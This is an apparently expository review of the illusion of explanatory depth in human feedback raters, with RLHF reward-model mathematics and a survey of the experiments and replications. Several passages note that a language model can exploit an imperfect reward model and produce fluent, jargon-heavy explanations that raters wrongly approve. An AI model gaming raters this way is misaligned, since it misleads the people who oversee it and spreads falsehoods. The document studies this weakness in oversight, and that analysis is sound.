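# The illusion of explanatory depth in human feedback raters and its effect on oversight

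## How human ratings train language models, and what it means to overrate one's understanding

The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overestimate how well one can explain how something works. It usually shows when people try to explain something, such as a zipper, and then rate their understanding lower than they did before. The illusion matters for artificial intelligence because developers train language models partly on the judgments of raters, who read a model's answers and record which one is better. Many of those answers are explanations, and raters who overestimate their understanding of a subject have little reason to check a wrong explanation before approving it.

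In an invented but ordinary case, a rater compares two answers to the question of why salt melts ice on roads. The rater half understands the topic, remembering from school that salt has something to do with freezing points. Answer A says in two sentences that salt dissolves in the thin film of water on the ice, and that salt water freezes at a lower temperature than pure water, so the ice keeps melting below 0°C. Answer B has four paragraphs under a heading, and says that sodium chloride reacts with the ice and releases heat, which melts the ice from the top down. B is wrong, since dissolving ordinary salt in water absorbs a little heat. But it names the compound, offers a mechanism and reads like a textbook. The rater can follow every sentence, mistakes that for understanding the explanation, and chooses B.

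The dataset now records that B beat A, but not why. The rater may have preferred B for its length or its chemistry vocabulary. If most raters share the weakness, hiring more of them will not cancel the mistake, because their errors are all in the same direction.

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people compared pairs of AI answers online and then justified their choices. On some trials, Wu secretly showed them the answer they had rejected as if it were the one they had picked, and participants missed 91% of these swaps. For the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star, one participant chose an answer about the planet Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which describes Lucifer as a planet and never explains the name, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". The study shows how readily someone doing a rater's job can produce a reason for a bad answer.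 It does not measure the illusion of explanatory depth, because it tested whether people noticed the swap, and people may simply defend what they believe they chose.

### From a label to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such clicks to change a model. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three stages. First, developers take a model that has only learned to continue text and train it on example conversations until it answers questions. Next, they collect comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two or more answers from a model, and a preference label, which records that a rater judged one answer better than another. They use the labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes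 high-scoring answers more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with the textbook, gives the usual reason for asking raters for comparisons, which is that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Comparing is a sensible way to save effort, but it removes a safeguard. A rater who had to write the ideal answer about salt would need to explain the melting and would probably notice that they could not, but they can choose between two finished answers without explaining it.

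The label also records little about the rater's judgement. Some interfaces offer a graded scale. Lambert describes an eight-point version from early RLHF work at the AI developer Anthropic, which runs from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. The developers still reduced each response to a binary signal before training the reward model, so a rater who was certain of B and one who only leaned towards B produced the same label.

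To learn from these marks, developers typically take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score $r$. They then connect scores to labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Suppose the reward model gives the correct salt answer, A, a score of 2 and the wrong one, B, a score of 1. The predicted chance that a rater prefers A depends only on the difference between the scores, so here it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, and an unexpected label produces a bigger adjustment than an expected one. Differentiating the logarithm of each label's predicted probability gives the size of the adjustment. At these scores, a correct label for A would push the scores apart with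 a strength of 0.27, while the mistaken label for B pushes the other way with a strength of 0.73, almost three times as hard.

Over many labels, the scores settle where the formula matches the raters' votes. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer B on pairs like this one, the best-fitting reward model scores B higher by ln(70/30), about 0.85, whether or not B is the true answer.

The last stage then trains the language model to maximise

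$$\text{average reward} - \tau \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{ref}$ is the model it started from, and $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first has moved from the second. The number $\tau$ sets how much that movement costs. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty as a guard against an imperfect reward model, whose weaknesses the language model may otherwise exploit. They also give the solution: the ideal trained model multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor proportional to $\exp(r/\tau)$. With B ahead by 0.85 and $\tau$ at 0.5, a model that began equally likely to write A or B would end up writing B more than five times as often. The raters had split 70 to 30. The penalty limits how far the model can travel, but it carries no information about which labels were mistaken, and a smaller $\tau$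 would magnify the raters' lean even further.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, a method called direct preference optimization. This method uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, so mistaken labels affect it too.

To account for unreliable raters, statisticians commonly use a method, described by Liu and colleagues, that multiplies the score difference by a reliability number $\beta$ for each rater, with $r$ now standing for the true quality of an answer. If A is better by 1, a rater with $\beta = 1$ picks it 73% of the time, a rater with $\beta = 0.2$ picks it 55% of the time, and a rater with $\beta = 0$ picks it 50% of the time. This works for carelessness but fits the salt rater badly, because a rater with a positive $\beta$ never prefers the worse answer more than half the time, whereas a rater won over by length and jargon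 will. A single $\beta$ is also too crude for someone who is reliable on cooking but not on chemistry, and some newer models let it vary with the kind of prompt.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe what these formulas assume about labels: each rater has a preference about the answers, the task captures it, and pooling raters who disagree recovers the true signal. They think this is reasonable where one answer is clearly better, and doubt it most for value-laden or unfamiliar questions, where people may respond without holding a real opinion. One sign of this, they suggest, is a person rating the same item differently on two occasions. The salt rater sincerely prefers B and would probably choose it again next week, so this test would not flag them. A label can therefore reward a false explanation even when the rater has a real preference and the task captures it.

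### What counts as overrating one's understanding

Felt understanding is how well a person says they understand something, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Demonstrated understanding is how well the same person can explain it, answer questions about it or find an error in it. The illusion of explanatory depth occurs when a person's felt understanding exceeds their demonstrated understanding.

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. If a rater says "80% sure" on a hundred comparisons and picks the better answer in eighty of them, they are well calibrated at that level. A well-calibrated rater can still overrate their own understanding. For example, they may have learned from experience that answers with a certain kind of worked example tend to be correct, and may know quite accurately how often this holds, yet overrate how well they could explain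 the subjects involved.

A surface cue is a feature that a reader can notice without checking the content, such as length, jargon, fluency or an assertive tone. The heading and the chemical name in answer B are surface cues. Such cues are some evidence of knowledge, since people who know a subject often write about it more fluently. They become weaker evidence once training rewards them, because a model can then produce them without the knowledge that used to accompany them.

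General overconfidence is broader than the illusion of explanatory depth. It includes excess confidence about plain facts, and the illusion does not seem to extend to all of those. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, note that knowledge of the world's capital cities appears to be immune to the illusion, and they treat such exceptions as what separates it from general overconfidence. An intuitive reason is that someone asked for the capital of Mongolia either produces a name or notices that they can't, whereas someone with a vague sense of how salt works on ice can mistake it for an explanation until they have to give one.

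The Dunning–Kruger effect, in its usual form, is the claim that the people who do worst on a test overestimate their results the most. The illusion of explanatory depth isn't limited to people who perform badly, and even a capable engineer can overestimate how well they understand a zipper. A developer who worried only about the Dunning–Kruger effect might therefore screen out the weakest raters and consider the problem solved.

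Giving a wrong label is also different from overrating one's understanding. A rater who knows they don't understand how salt works may pick B only because the interface requires a choice. That label is wrong, but the rater hasn't overrated anything. Another rater may correctly pick A without understanding the subject, because A is shorter and they are in a hurry. A third may pick A while confidently believing that salt works by soaking up the water. This rater has the illusion, but the label is still correct. So nobody can detect the illusion from the labels, even by checking them against the right answers. Detecting it requires measuring both a person's felt understanding of a subject and their demonstrated understanding of it.

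### Where people still do the rating

Human labels are no longer the only practical way to run RLHF. A program can check the final answer to a math problem, or whether a response follows an instruction such as starting every sentence with the letter g, and mark the correct response as preferred. Training on such automatic checks is now one of the main areas of innovation, according to the September 2026 version of Lambert's book. Where no program can check the answer, an AI judge often supplies the comparison, largely because it is cheaper. One human preference costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent.

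People are still part of the process. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but doesn't say how much of the training signal comes from them. NVIDIA has combined human preference data with AI feedback for several of its models. Lambert also cites research in which the best results came from sending most examples to an AI judge and a set of difficult ones to people. That arrangement makes sense if people understand the difficult examples, but those are also the ones raters are most likely to understand only partly.

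Human judgments can also influence training indirectly. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) used people's comparisons of pairs of long research reports to train a model that writes a marking scheme for each query. The model received a reward when its scheme ranked the human-preferred report above the rejected one. The schemes then supplied the reward for training a report-writing model. Human raters do not score the final reports, but whatever led them to prefer one report over another can still shape the marking criteria.

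Lambert's rule of thumb for choosing between human and AI feedback is that human data is noisy but has little bias, and AI feedback is the reverse. The claim about human data may not hold if raters overrate their understanding, because errors that follow surface cues recur across raters and do not average out as noise would. Lambert also warns in the same book that preference data is prone to biases towards verbosity and certain formatting habits, and that the opening of an answer can disproportionately influence which answer a rater prefers.

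## The original experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth

The standard test of whether people overrate their understanding comes from *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, published in 2002 by Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. In the first six of their twelve studies, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after trying to explain how devices work. The next four compared knowledge of devices with other kinds of knowledge, and the last two tested possible causes of the overrating. Participants judged only their own knowledge and never chose between two answers, so any conclusion about feedback raters drawn from these experiments is an inference.

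### What a participant did

Participants first learned to rate their understanding on a scale from 1 to 7, with a crossbow as a worked example of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?* describes a 7 as "a perfectly detailed mental blueprint" and a 1 as little more than a vague image. The training matters because "understand" can mean many things, and untrained participants could reasonably claim a 6 for knowing what a crossbow is for and which way to point it.

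They then rated how well they understood 48 items. Willenbring reprints the full list in *Illusions of Explanatory Depth (IOED)*. Most of the items are machines, such as a zipper, a flush toilet, a can opener, a helicopter, and a microchip. The list also includes the liver, the heart, and how the US Supreme Court determines whether a law is constitutional.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how each participant then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, with a causal chain connecting the steps. For example, a proper explanation of a zipper would include the Y-shaped channel in the slider, which brings the two rows of teeth together at an angle so that each tooth drops into a gap on the other side, and the wedge inside the slider, which forces the rows apart on the way down. Writing only that pulling the slider makes the teeth lock would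 not be enough, although most people can use a zipper without knowing more than that.

After writing, participants rated the item again. Ylikoski (2009) notes in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that the new rating concerned their initial knowledge. A participant who moved from 5 to 3 was therefore saying that the 5 had been a mistake, not that the exercise had confused them.

Participants then answered a diagnostic question on a point that experts consider central to understanding the item. For the helicopter, the question was how it goes from hovering to flying forwards. Someone who knows only that the rotor pushes air downwards can explain why a helicopter stays up, but probably can't answer this question. Ylikoski's philosophical account of understanding supports testing people this way, because it treats understanding as an ability that people show by working out what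 would happen if something were different. Participants re-rated their initial knowledge after the question, and again after reading a short expert explanation of the device.

Finally, after reading the expert's account, participants rated their understanding of the item again, and the ratings went back up. This is some evidence that the earlier falls weren't just participants becoming discouraged during the session. This step is also the most similar to a rater's job, since the person has just read someone else's fluent explanation and feels better informed. But participants didn't have to explain the device a second time, so the experiment can't show how much of their regained confidence was justified.

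### How far the ratings fell

The first study used 16 Yale graduate students, and the second repeated it with 33 Yale undergraduates. In both, participants lowered their ratings of their initial knowledge. Ylikoski describes the drops across the studies as strong and says participants were often shocked by their own ignorance.

The average fall in ratings was moderate. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of d = 0.49, which Johnson and colleagues had calculated from the means and standard deviations in the second and third studies, so the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 1.5 points, a plausible number used here for illustration, that would be roughly 0.7 of a point on the 7-point scale. The typical participant's rating dropped only somewhat, though some presumably dropped a lot further than others.

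The samples were also small by current standards. Gaviria and Corredor calculated that they needed 64 people in each condition of their experiment to detect an effect of that size with 80% power. Rozenblit and Keil needed fewer because they compared each person's later ratings with their earlier ones, but 16 is still not many. Their case depends more on the repetitions than on any single study.

The third study repeated the experiment with undergraduates at a less selective university, in case Yale students were unusually sure of themselves. The fourth had people explain different items from the list, in case the first few devices happened to be misleading. Ratings fell again in both studies.

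Participants may also have given careless first ratings because nothing seemed to depend on them. In the fifth study, Rozenblit and Keil warned people that they would have to explain some of the items and answer questions about them. Their ratings fell less after this warning, but the fall was still statistically significant. Carelessness may account for part of the effect, but people who knew a test was coming still rated themselves too highly. Feedback raters normally get no such warning, because their job rarely includes a test of whether they can explain the answer they chose.

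In the sixth study, independent judges scored the written explanations. Participants' self-ratings could have fallen because the first ratings were too high or because participants later became too modest. The judges' scores agreed better with the later ratings than with the first ones, which suggests that the later ratings were more accurate. However, people may understand more than they manage to write down, and the judges saw only the written explanations. Later researchers added control groups and questioned what the fall in self-ratings measures.

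### The same test with children

Candice Mills and Frank Keil adapted the method for children in *Knowing the Limits of One's Understanding* (2004). They ran two studies, each with 48 children from kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade, roughly five to ten years old. Children rated their knowledge, explained what they could and then rated themselves again. Adults rated the quality of the explanations.

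Second and fourth graders showed a clear illusion for devices. After trying to explain a device, they recognised that they had first rated their understanding too high. They didn't show this illusion for procedures. By about age seven, children already show the pattern Rozenblit and Keil found in university students, so it is hard to attribute the pattern to higher education or to an adult's wish to look competent in front of a psychologist.

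The kindergartners didn't show the same clear pattern, and that result is harder to interpret. A child whose rating doesn't change may have judged their knowledge correctly from the start, or may have given a poor explanation and been happy with it. The test reveals an illusion only when a person notices that their explanation has failed, so when a rating doesn't change, researchers must separately check the quality of the explanation. The same applies to an adult rater who writes a bad justification and feels no less sure afterwards.

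### Why recipes and capital cities matter

Rozenblit and Keil claimed that the illusion was more specific than general overconfidence. To support this, they repeated the same sequence of tasks with other kinds of knowledge. People rated how well they knew the capitals of various countries and then tried to name them. They rated their knowledge of procedures, such as cooking pasta or making an international phone call, and then wrote out the steps. Others rated how well they knew the plots of films and then told the story. A further study used natural phenomena, such as tides and earthquakes.

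Ratings for natural phenomena fell substantially, as they had for devices. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, summarise the results for other kinds of knowledge as no illusion for procedures and a greatly diminished one for facts and film plots. Meyers and colleagues treat knowledge of capital cities as apparently immune to the illusion, but Rozenblit and Keil reported that ratings for capitals fell, though less than for devices, so it is safer to describe the illusion for facts as much weaker than as absent.

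This comparison also partly serves as a control for the effects of repeated rating. Rating the same thing repeatedly may make people more modest, or lead them to guess that the experimenter wants a lower number. But people who wrote out recipes also gave repeated ratings, and theirs stayed steady. The drop in ratings for a zipper must therefore have a cause that is absent or nearly absent for a pasta recipe.

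Ylikoski also applies this to an argument by the philosopher J. D. Trout, who had claimed that the sense of understanding is unreliable because people are overconfident in general. Juslin, Winman and Olsson had criticised the methods of research on general overconfidence in 2000, and if they are right, Trout's argument is weakened. The Yale experiments don't depend on that research, so the criticism wouldn't affect them. They also support a more limited conclusion, that the sense of understanding goes wrong in a particular area and works tolerably well elsewhere.

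The comparison between explaining devices and naming capitals has a weakness, though. An explanation of a quartz watch can be partly right, but the name of a capital is either right or wrong, so a 7-point scale has little to measure. The experiments show that ratings fall more for explanations, but they can't easily separate the effect of explaining from the effect of answers being right to varying degrees. This may not matter much to someone worried about raters, because the explanations raters judge can also be partly right.

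### Four proposed causes

Rozenblit and Keil suggested four reasons why explanations in particular mislead people, and Ylikoski sets out all of them.

One explanation for the illusion is that people mistake information they can see in an object for information they remember. A person holding a can opener can see the wheel, the blade and the handle, and can work out what each does while turning it, so they feel they know how a can opener works. When they have to write an explanation without the can opener, they no longer have much of that information.

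The last two of the twelve studies give this idea some support. Across devices, people overestimated their understanding more when the ratio of visible to hidden parts was higher. This is the opposite of what one might expect, but a device with hidden parts, such as a microchip, at least looks hard to understand. The result is a correlation across devices, and those with visible parts may differ in other ways, such as being more familiar.

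Another cause of the illusion is confusion between levels of explanation. A car's brakes slow the wheels, but the brake lines and pads have workings of their own. Ylikoski describes how a person who grasps what the brakes do can feel a rush of insight and wrongly assume that they also understand the levels below. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people who can describe what they observe of a natural phenomenon may likewise assume that they understand the mechanism behind it.

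Everyday language adds to the confusion because "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use this?" *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of a person who asks the question while trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker. They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves work. If people hear the experimenter's question in the same way, they may rate how well they can *use* a device, and realize only when they start writing that the question was about its parts. The training with the crossbow should have reduced this misreading, but it may not have removed it.

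An explanation also has no obvious end point, unlike naming a capital or following a recipe. An explanation of how ibuprofen lowers a fever could stop at "it blocks an enzyme". It could also say that the enzyme helps make substances called prostaglandins, which signal the brain to raise the body's temperature, and then describe how the drug fits the enzyme. Since people rarely know in advance what a complete explanation would include, they can't easily test themselves against it, and they can feel they have finished wherever they stop.

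The fourth cause is lack of practice. People seldom have to explain how anything works from start to finish, so they have few past failures to learn from. They cook and give directions far more often, and they tend to find out when they get those wrong. This would help explain why ratings for procedures dropped so little.

The sense of understanding can still be useful. Ylikoski reports Keil's view that it helps people decide when to stop looking for more information. Tracing every device down to its physics would take too long, and a rough sense of knowing enough is usually sufficient for everyday tasks such as flushing a toilet. It is less suitable for a rater, because catching an error can require much more knowledge than using a device does.

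On the traditional account, people mistake a general grasp of how the world works for knowledge of specific mechanisms. Gaviria and Corredor point out that this doesn't explain why the illusion is larger for some mechanisms than for others. They cite work by Fisher and Keil in which people with undergraduate degrees overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. People may rate themselves partly by what they think they ought to know. In earlier studies, Gaviria and Corredor had found support for this idea, as the illusion was larger for topics that people thought it desirable to be able to explain. But in their 2024 experiment, which used data from 255 students, they found no direct effect of desirability, so the idea remains unsettled.

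### Which rated answers resemble the vulnerable items

Raters use all the kinds of knowledge that Rozenblit and Keil compared, often within the same hour. The table matches invented examples of questions a rater might see to the closest kind of knowledge in the experiments. The last column describes what happened when participants rated their own knowledge, and none of them rated a model's answer.

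| Question put to the model | Kind of knowledge | What happened to self-ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why does this program crash when two people log in at once? | How a device works | Clear fall |
| How does ibuprofen lower a fever? | How a natural process works | Clear fall |
| What is the capital of Mongolia? | Fact | Much smaller fall |
| What happens in *Casablanca*? | Narrative | Much smaller fall |
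| How do I make risotto? | Procedure | No fall |

The question about the program shows how the proposed causes could apply to a rater. Suppose the model answers that the crash is caused by a "race condition", meaning that two parts of the program are changing the same data at the same time, and offers a corrected version. The rater has heard of race conditions, and this high-level knowledge may feel like an understanding of how this particular crash happens. The code is also on the screen, so the rater can follow the answer line by line without remembering any of it. The explanation also sounds complete, although it may not identify the data that both logins are changing.

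Running the corrected program would help, but it tests the fix more than the explanation. If the new version happens to slow one of the logins, the crash may disappear for a while even though the model's explanation of it is wrong. The rater would then see a working program and could reasonably approve the false explanation.

Many answers mix procedures, facts and explanations. A risotto recipe gives a procedure, but it may also explain that stirring rubs starch off the rice and thickens the liquid. An answer about ibuprofen may give the dose, which the rater can look up, and describe a mechanism that the rater only partly understands. One preference label covers the entire answer, so a rater who has correctly checked the dose may carry that confidence over to the mechanism. The experiments didn't test whether this happens.

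A small fall in self-rated knowledge also doesn't guarantee a correct label, because raters who know that they don't know the capital of Mongolia may still guess. But they can also look up the answer or skip the question, while raters who overestimate how well they understand a mechanism may see no reason to do either.

Specialists hired to rate the difficult explanations should catch errors that other raters miss. A pharmacologist, for example, certainly knows more about how drugs act than most raters do. But if Fisher and Keil's finding carries over to rating work, specialists may overrate themselves most in the subject they were hired for. They also have no correct expert explanation to compare with their own, unlike the participants at Yale, who each received one at the end of the session.

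## What the replications show, and what the fall in ratings measures

Psychologists have repeated the Yale experiment many times since 2002, and people usually lower their ratings after trying to explain something, whether it is a household device, a mental disorder, a historical event or a government policy. It is less clear what the fall measures. Rozenblit and Keil thought explaining a device exposed gaps in what a person knew about it. But people also lower their ratings for devices they haven't explained, and lower them slightly even when they have explained nothing.

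In a typical replication, Wilson and Marsh's *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation* (2023), 51 students explained five devices, and their average rating of their own understanding fell from 4.23 to 3.54. About 65% of the students lowered their rating for the zipper, but 16% raised it. For the flush toilet, 39% lowered their rating and 31% raised it, and the average fall was not statistically significant.

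The students also judged their own explanations. Those who felt they had left more out lowered their ratings further, as did those whose explanations had fewer causal links (places where one part acts on another). Their judgments of accuracy made no significant difference once Wilson and Marsh controlled for completeness. People may therefore notice a missing step more readily than a wrong one. A rater who wrote the wrong explanation "Salt reacts with the ice and the heat melts it" might feel as sure as before, because it has no obvious gap.

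### Explaining one device lowers the ratings for others

In the usual experiment, participants re-rate only the devices they have explained. Meyers and colleagues had 240 people rate how well they understood six devices, explain one, and then re-rate all six. Ratings for the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60, as expected, but ratings for the other five also fell, from 3.99 to 3.45. After explaining how a piano key makes a sound, for instance, people felt they knew less about speedometers.

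Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that ratings fell *more* for the other devices, because the pattern varied from device to device. But any fall in those ratings is hard to explain on the usual account, because trying to explain a piano key can show someone what they don't know about piano keys but shouldn't tell them anything about speedometers.

The illusions may be linked, so that someone who finds they can't say how a zipper's teeth lock together also realises they can't say how a sewing machine joins two threads. If so, explaining a device should lower ratings most for the devices that resemble it. Participants rated how similar each pair of devices was, and Meyers and colleagues found no relation between similarity and the size of the fall. This is evidence against the idea but doesn't rule it out, because participants judged general resemblance, not whether two devices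 work in the same way.

Roeder and Nelson had found the same spread in an unpublished manuscript from 2015. In one example, people who explained how a national flat tax might work then felt they knew less about how to introduce merit-based pay for teachers. Their three experiments gave mixed results on whether explaining the same topic lowers ratings more than explaining a different one.

Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, directly compared ratings for explained and unexplained devices, using 69 students and twelve household devices. Each student explained six devices, re-rating their understanding of each one straight after explaining it, and then re-rated the other six. Average ratings for both sets started at about 4.1. The reported averages imply a fall of roughly 0.5 for the explained devices and 0.9 for the others. Wilson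 and Marsh suggest that people overgeneralise from their failures.

The order of the tasks might also account for this. Students re-rated their first device after one attempt at explaining, but re-rated all the unexplained devices after six. If each disappointing explanation lowers confidence a little more, the last ratings will be the lowest.

### What happens when people explain nothing

People might also lower a rating simply because someone asked them twice. First answers to questions about oneself tend to be higher than later ones, a pattern psychologists call initial elevation bias. A participant may also take the repeated question as a hint that the first answer was exaggerated. The steady ratings for recipes in the Yale experiments are evidence against this, but recipes differ from zippers in other ways. A better test uses the same items and omits only the explanation.

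Meyers and colleagues did this in two more experiments, with 327 and 264 people. They preregistered all three of their experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data. Some participants explained one item, while others copied out a description of a bedroom that was about as long as a typical explanation. Everyone rated six items before and after the task. The larger experiment used the same devices as before. The smaller one used two devices, two natural phenomena such as earthquakes, and two political or economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the average American.

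The people who copied out the bedroom lowered their ratings too. The fall in the explanation group therefore combines the effect of explaining with the fall that happens anyway when people rate themselves twice. Subtracting the copying group's fall gives an estimate of the effect of explaining. The table shows this in points on the 7-point scale.

| Experiment | Items re-rated | Fall after explaining | Fall after copying | Difference |
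| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 327 people | The explained item | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 327 people | The other five | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 264 people | The explained item | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 264 people | The other five | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

In the larger experiment, ratings for the explained item fell by 0.36 of a point after people explained it, but about half of that fall also occurred in the copying group, which did no explaining. Without that group, the whole fall would seem to be an effect of explaining. In the smaller experiment, explaining added only 0.06 of a point to the fall for the explained item. This estimate is imprecise because it depends on a single item per person. If people's changes varied as much as in the experiment with 240 people, the margin of error is roughly 0.27 in either direction.

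The average over all six items is more stable, and it is directly comparable to the copying group's figure, which is also an average over six. By that measure, explaining one item lowered ratings by about 0.24 of a point more than copying did in both experiments. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Wilson describes the copying group's fall as significantly smaller than the others, but this is uncertain for the explained item alone.

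A quarter of a point is a small effect, but people may overrate themselves by more than that. The subtraction measures only how far explaining changed their minds, and they may still be overconfident afterwards. It may also remove some genuine correction, because a person asked about helicopters a second time may think harder and notice a gap in their understanding. Johnson and colleagues found in 2016 that people lower their ratings after just thinking about whether they could explain something, though by less than after writing the explanation.

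Two features of these experiments make the estimate less certain. More people finished the copying task than the explaining task (172 against 156 in the larger experiment, and 145 against 119 in the smaller), which suggests that some people quit when they had to explain. If the least reflective people quit, those who remained would be unusually ready to admit a gap in their understanding, and the measured fall would be too large. Meyers and colleagues reply that the effect was smaller in the experiment that lost more people. But the people who quit might equally have been those who found they couldn't explain anything, in which case the true fall would be larger. Wilson also objects that re-rating all the items together encourages people to compare them.

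According to Meyers and colleagues, most earlier researchers who included control groups found no fall in those groups' ratings. The amount to subtract from the experimental group's fall evidently depends on the procedure, so each experiment needs its own control group.

### Two effects of explaining

*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Waterloo, offers a way to reconcile the results. It proposes that failing to explain something shows people the gaps in their knowledge of that item and also makes them feel, for a while, less knowledgeable about most other things. The fall in people's ratings of their understanding of a zipper after they try to explain it would then include both effects.

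To test this, the thesis used ChatGPT to grade the participants' explanations. For explained items, ratings fell furthest when people had most overrated how well they would explain the item. This relation did not appear for the other items. Some of the relation is arithmetic, because the fall and the overrating are both calculated from the first rating, so an accidentally high first rating enlarges both.

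Wilson and Marsh avoided that problem in their 2024 experiment by comparing the fall in ratings with how complete the explanations felt and how many causal links they contained. Both measures predicted the fall for explained devices but not for unexplained ones. In a later sample of 133 students, Wilson confirmed the result for felt completeness but not for the number of links.

So the fall in a person's rating for an item they tried to explain probably reflects, in part, what they don't know about it. The fall for items they didn't explain looks more like a general loss of confidence, which could lead people to underrate subjects they know well. For example, an electrician who fails to explain a zipper might then underrate their knowledge of wiring.

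The thesis also only partly agrees with earlier findings on which kinds of knowledge people overrate. Participants overrated their knowledge of familiar film plots, where Rozenblit and Keil had found only a small effect. As in the original work, they didn't overrate their knowledge of common procedures. But when the list of items included common procedures, participants showed no illusion at all. The effect may depend on what else people are thinking about, and a list made up only of machines could exaggerate it. Or people may have been just as wrong about their knowledge as before, and the easier items kept their confidence up.

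### How much depends on the word "understand"

If people first rate how well they can use a zipper, and only later realise the question was about how it works, both ratings could be honest and accurate.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students, who all rated a list of devices and explained two of them, a zipper and a manual air pump. Some students received the original instructions, while others had to base their first ratings on how well they understood the devices' physical and mechanical workings. The new wording reduced the fall in ratings by 0.6 of a standard deviation. The fall disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper. Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla had found something similar in 2010, when they asked people how the *parts* of a ballpoint pen enable it to work.

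Other evidence suggests that wording can't explain the whole fall in ratings. In their two experiments with copying groups, Meyers and colleagues told participants before both ratings that understanding meant being able to describe how each step causes the next. Ratings for the six devices fell about as far as they had without this definition. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which nobody operates, although ratings fell slightly more for devices.

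Telling people what an explanation requires may not be enough to make them picture the parts. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral showed 329 students photographs of 41 devices. Half saw each device whole, and half saw it with its parts exposed, such as a car with its hood up or a stapler in six pieces. The students who saw whole devices rated their understanding at 5.37 on average, and those who saw the parts rated theirs at 4.22. The difference appeared for every device except the spray bottle. In a second experiment without pictures, true-or-false questions about mechanisms also produced lower ratings than questions about functions.

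Nobody had explained anything, yet that gap of more than a point is several times larger than what explaining added over copying. Rozenblit and Keil had found that people most overrated their understanding of devices with many visible parts. Such devices tend to have fewer parts altogether, which may be why people felt they understood them. When Zemla and Corral kept the device the same, seeing more of its parts made people less confident. But they didn't test whether the lower ratings were more accurate, and a student who knows a stapler well might still feel less confident after seeing a photograph of six loose pieces.

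The ambiguity of "understand" makes the illusion harder to measure, but raters can still fall for it. Someone who approves a false account of how a pump works because they have often used a pump has mistaken knowing how to use it for knowing how it works.

### Ordinary overconfidence and individual differences

If the illusion were just general overconfidence about how things like zippers work, whatever makes people overconfident should also enlarge the illusion. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) tested this with feelings of power, which earlier researchers had linked to overconfidence, in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

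In Körner and colleagues' first study, some participants imagined choosing a flatmate for their large apartment, and others imagined urgently needing a room in an unattractive one. All participants then rated their knowledge of either devices or procedures and explained three items. The researchers collected a second self-rating and had five judges score the explanations on the same scale. The judges' scores can also identify people who explain badly without noticing.

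Across the studies, power increased general overconfidence but had only a small effect on the illusion, whether alone or combined with narcissism. This is modest support for treating the illusion as separate from general overconfidence. Körner and colleagues also re-examined an earlier theory that abstract thinking produces the illusion, and found only weak support for it in the published results.

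Gaviria and Corredor tested whether careful thought keeps people from overrating their understanding. While students rated how well they understood events in their country's history, some had to remember harder patterns of dots and answer under time pressure. The extra load didn't directly increase the illusion. But in unplanned analyses, the illusion was larger among students who did worse on the memory tasks and smaller among those who scored higher on analytical thinking.

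Researchers often measure analytical thinking with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers, the tempting answer is that the crackers cost 50 cents, but they cost 25. Fernbach and colleagues had earlier found that people who do well on such problems overrate their understanding of commercial products less. The result for memory is harder to interpret, because a student who wasn't trying would probably do badly on the memory task and also give careless ratings.

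### How long the correction lasts

Wilson had 133 students explain six devices, then brought them back seven to ten days later. Their ratings for those devices had risen a little since the end of the first session but remained well below where they started. Explaining the same devices a second time lowered the ratings again, from 3.13 to 2.93, so some of the overconfidence had apparently come back.

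The second session also included six devices that the students had not rated before, such as a humidifier and a vacuum cleaner. Students' ratings for the new devices they were about to explain averaged 2.91, and explaining them didn't significantly lower the ratings. Wilson takes this as evidence that the earlier lesson had carried over to new devices. It may have, but nobody rated these devices before the first session, so perhaps the students knew less about humidifiers than about can openers.

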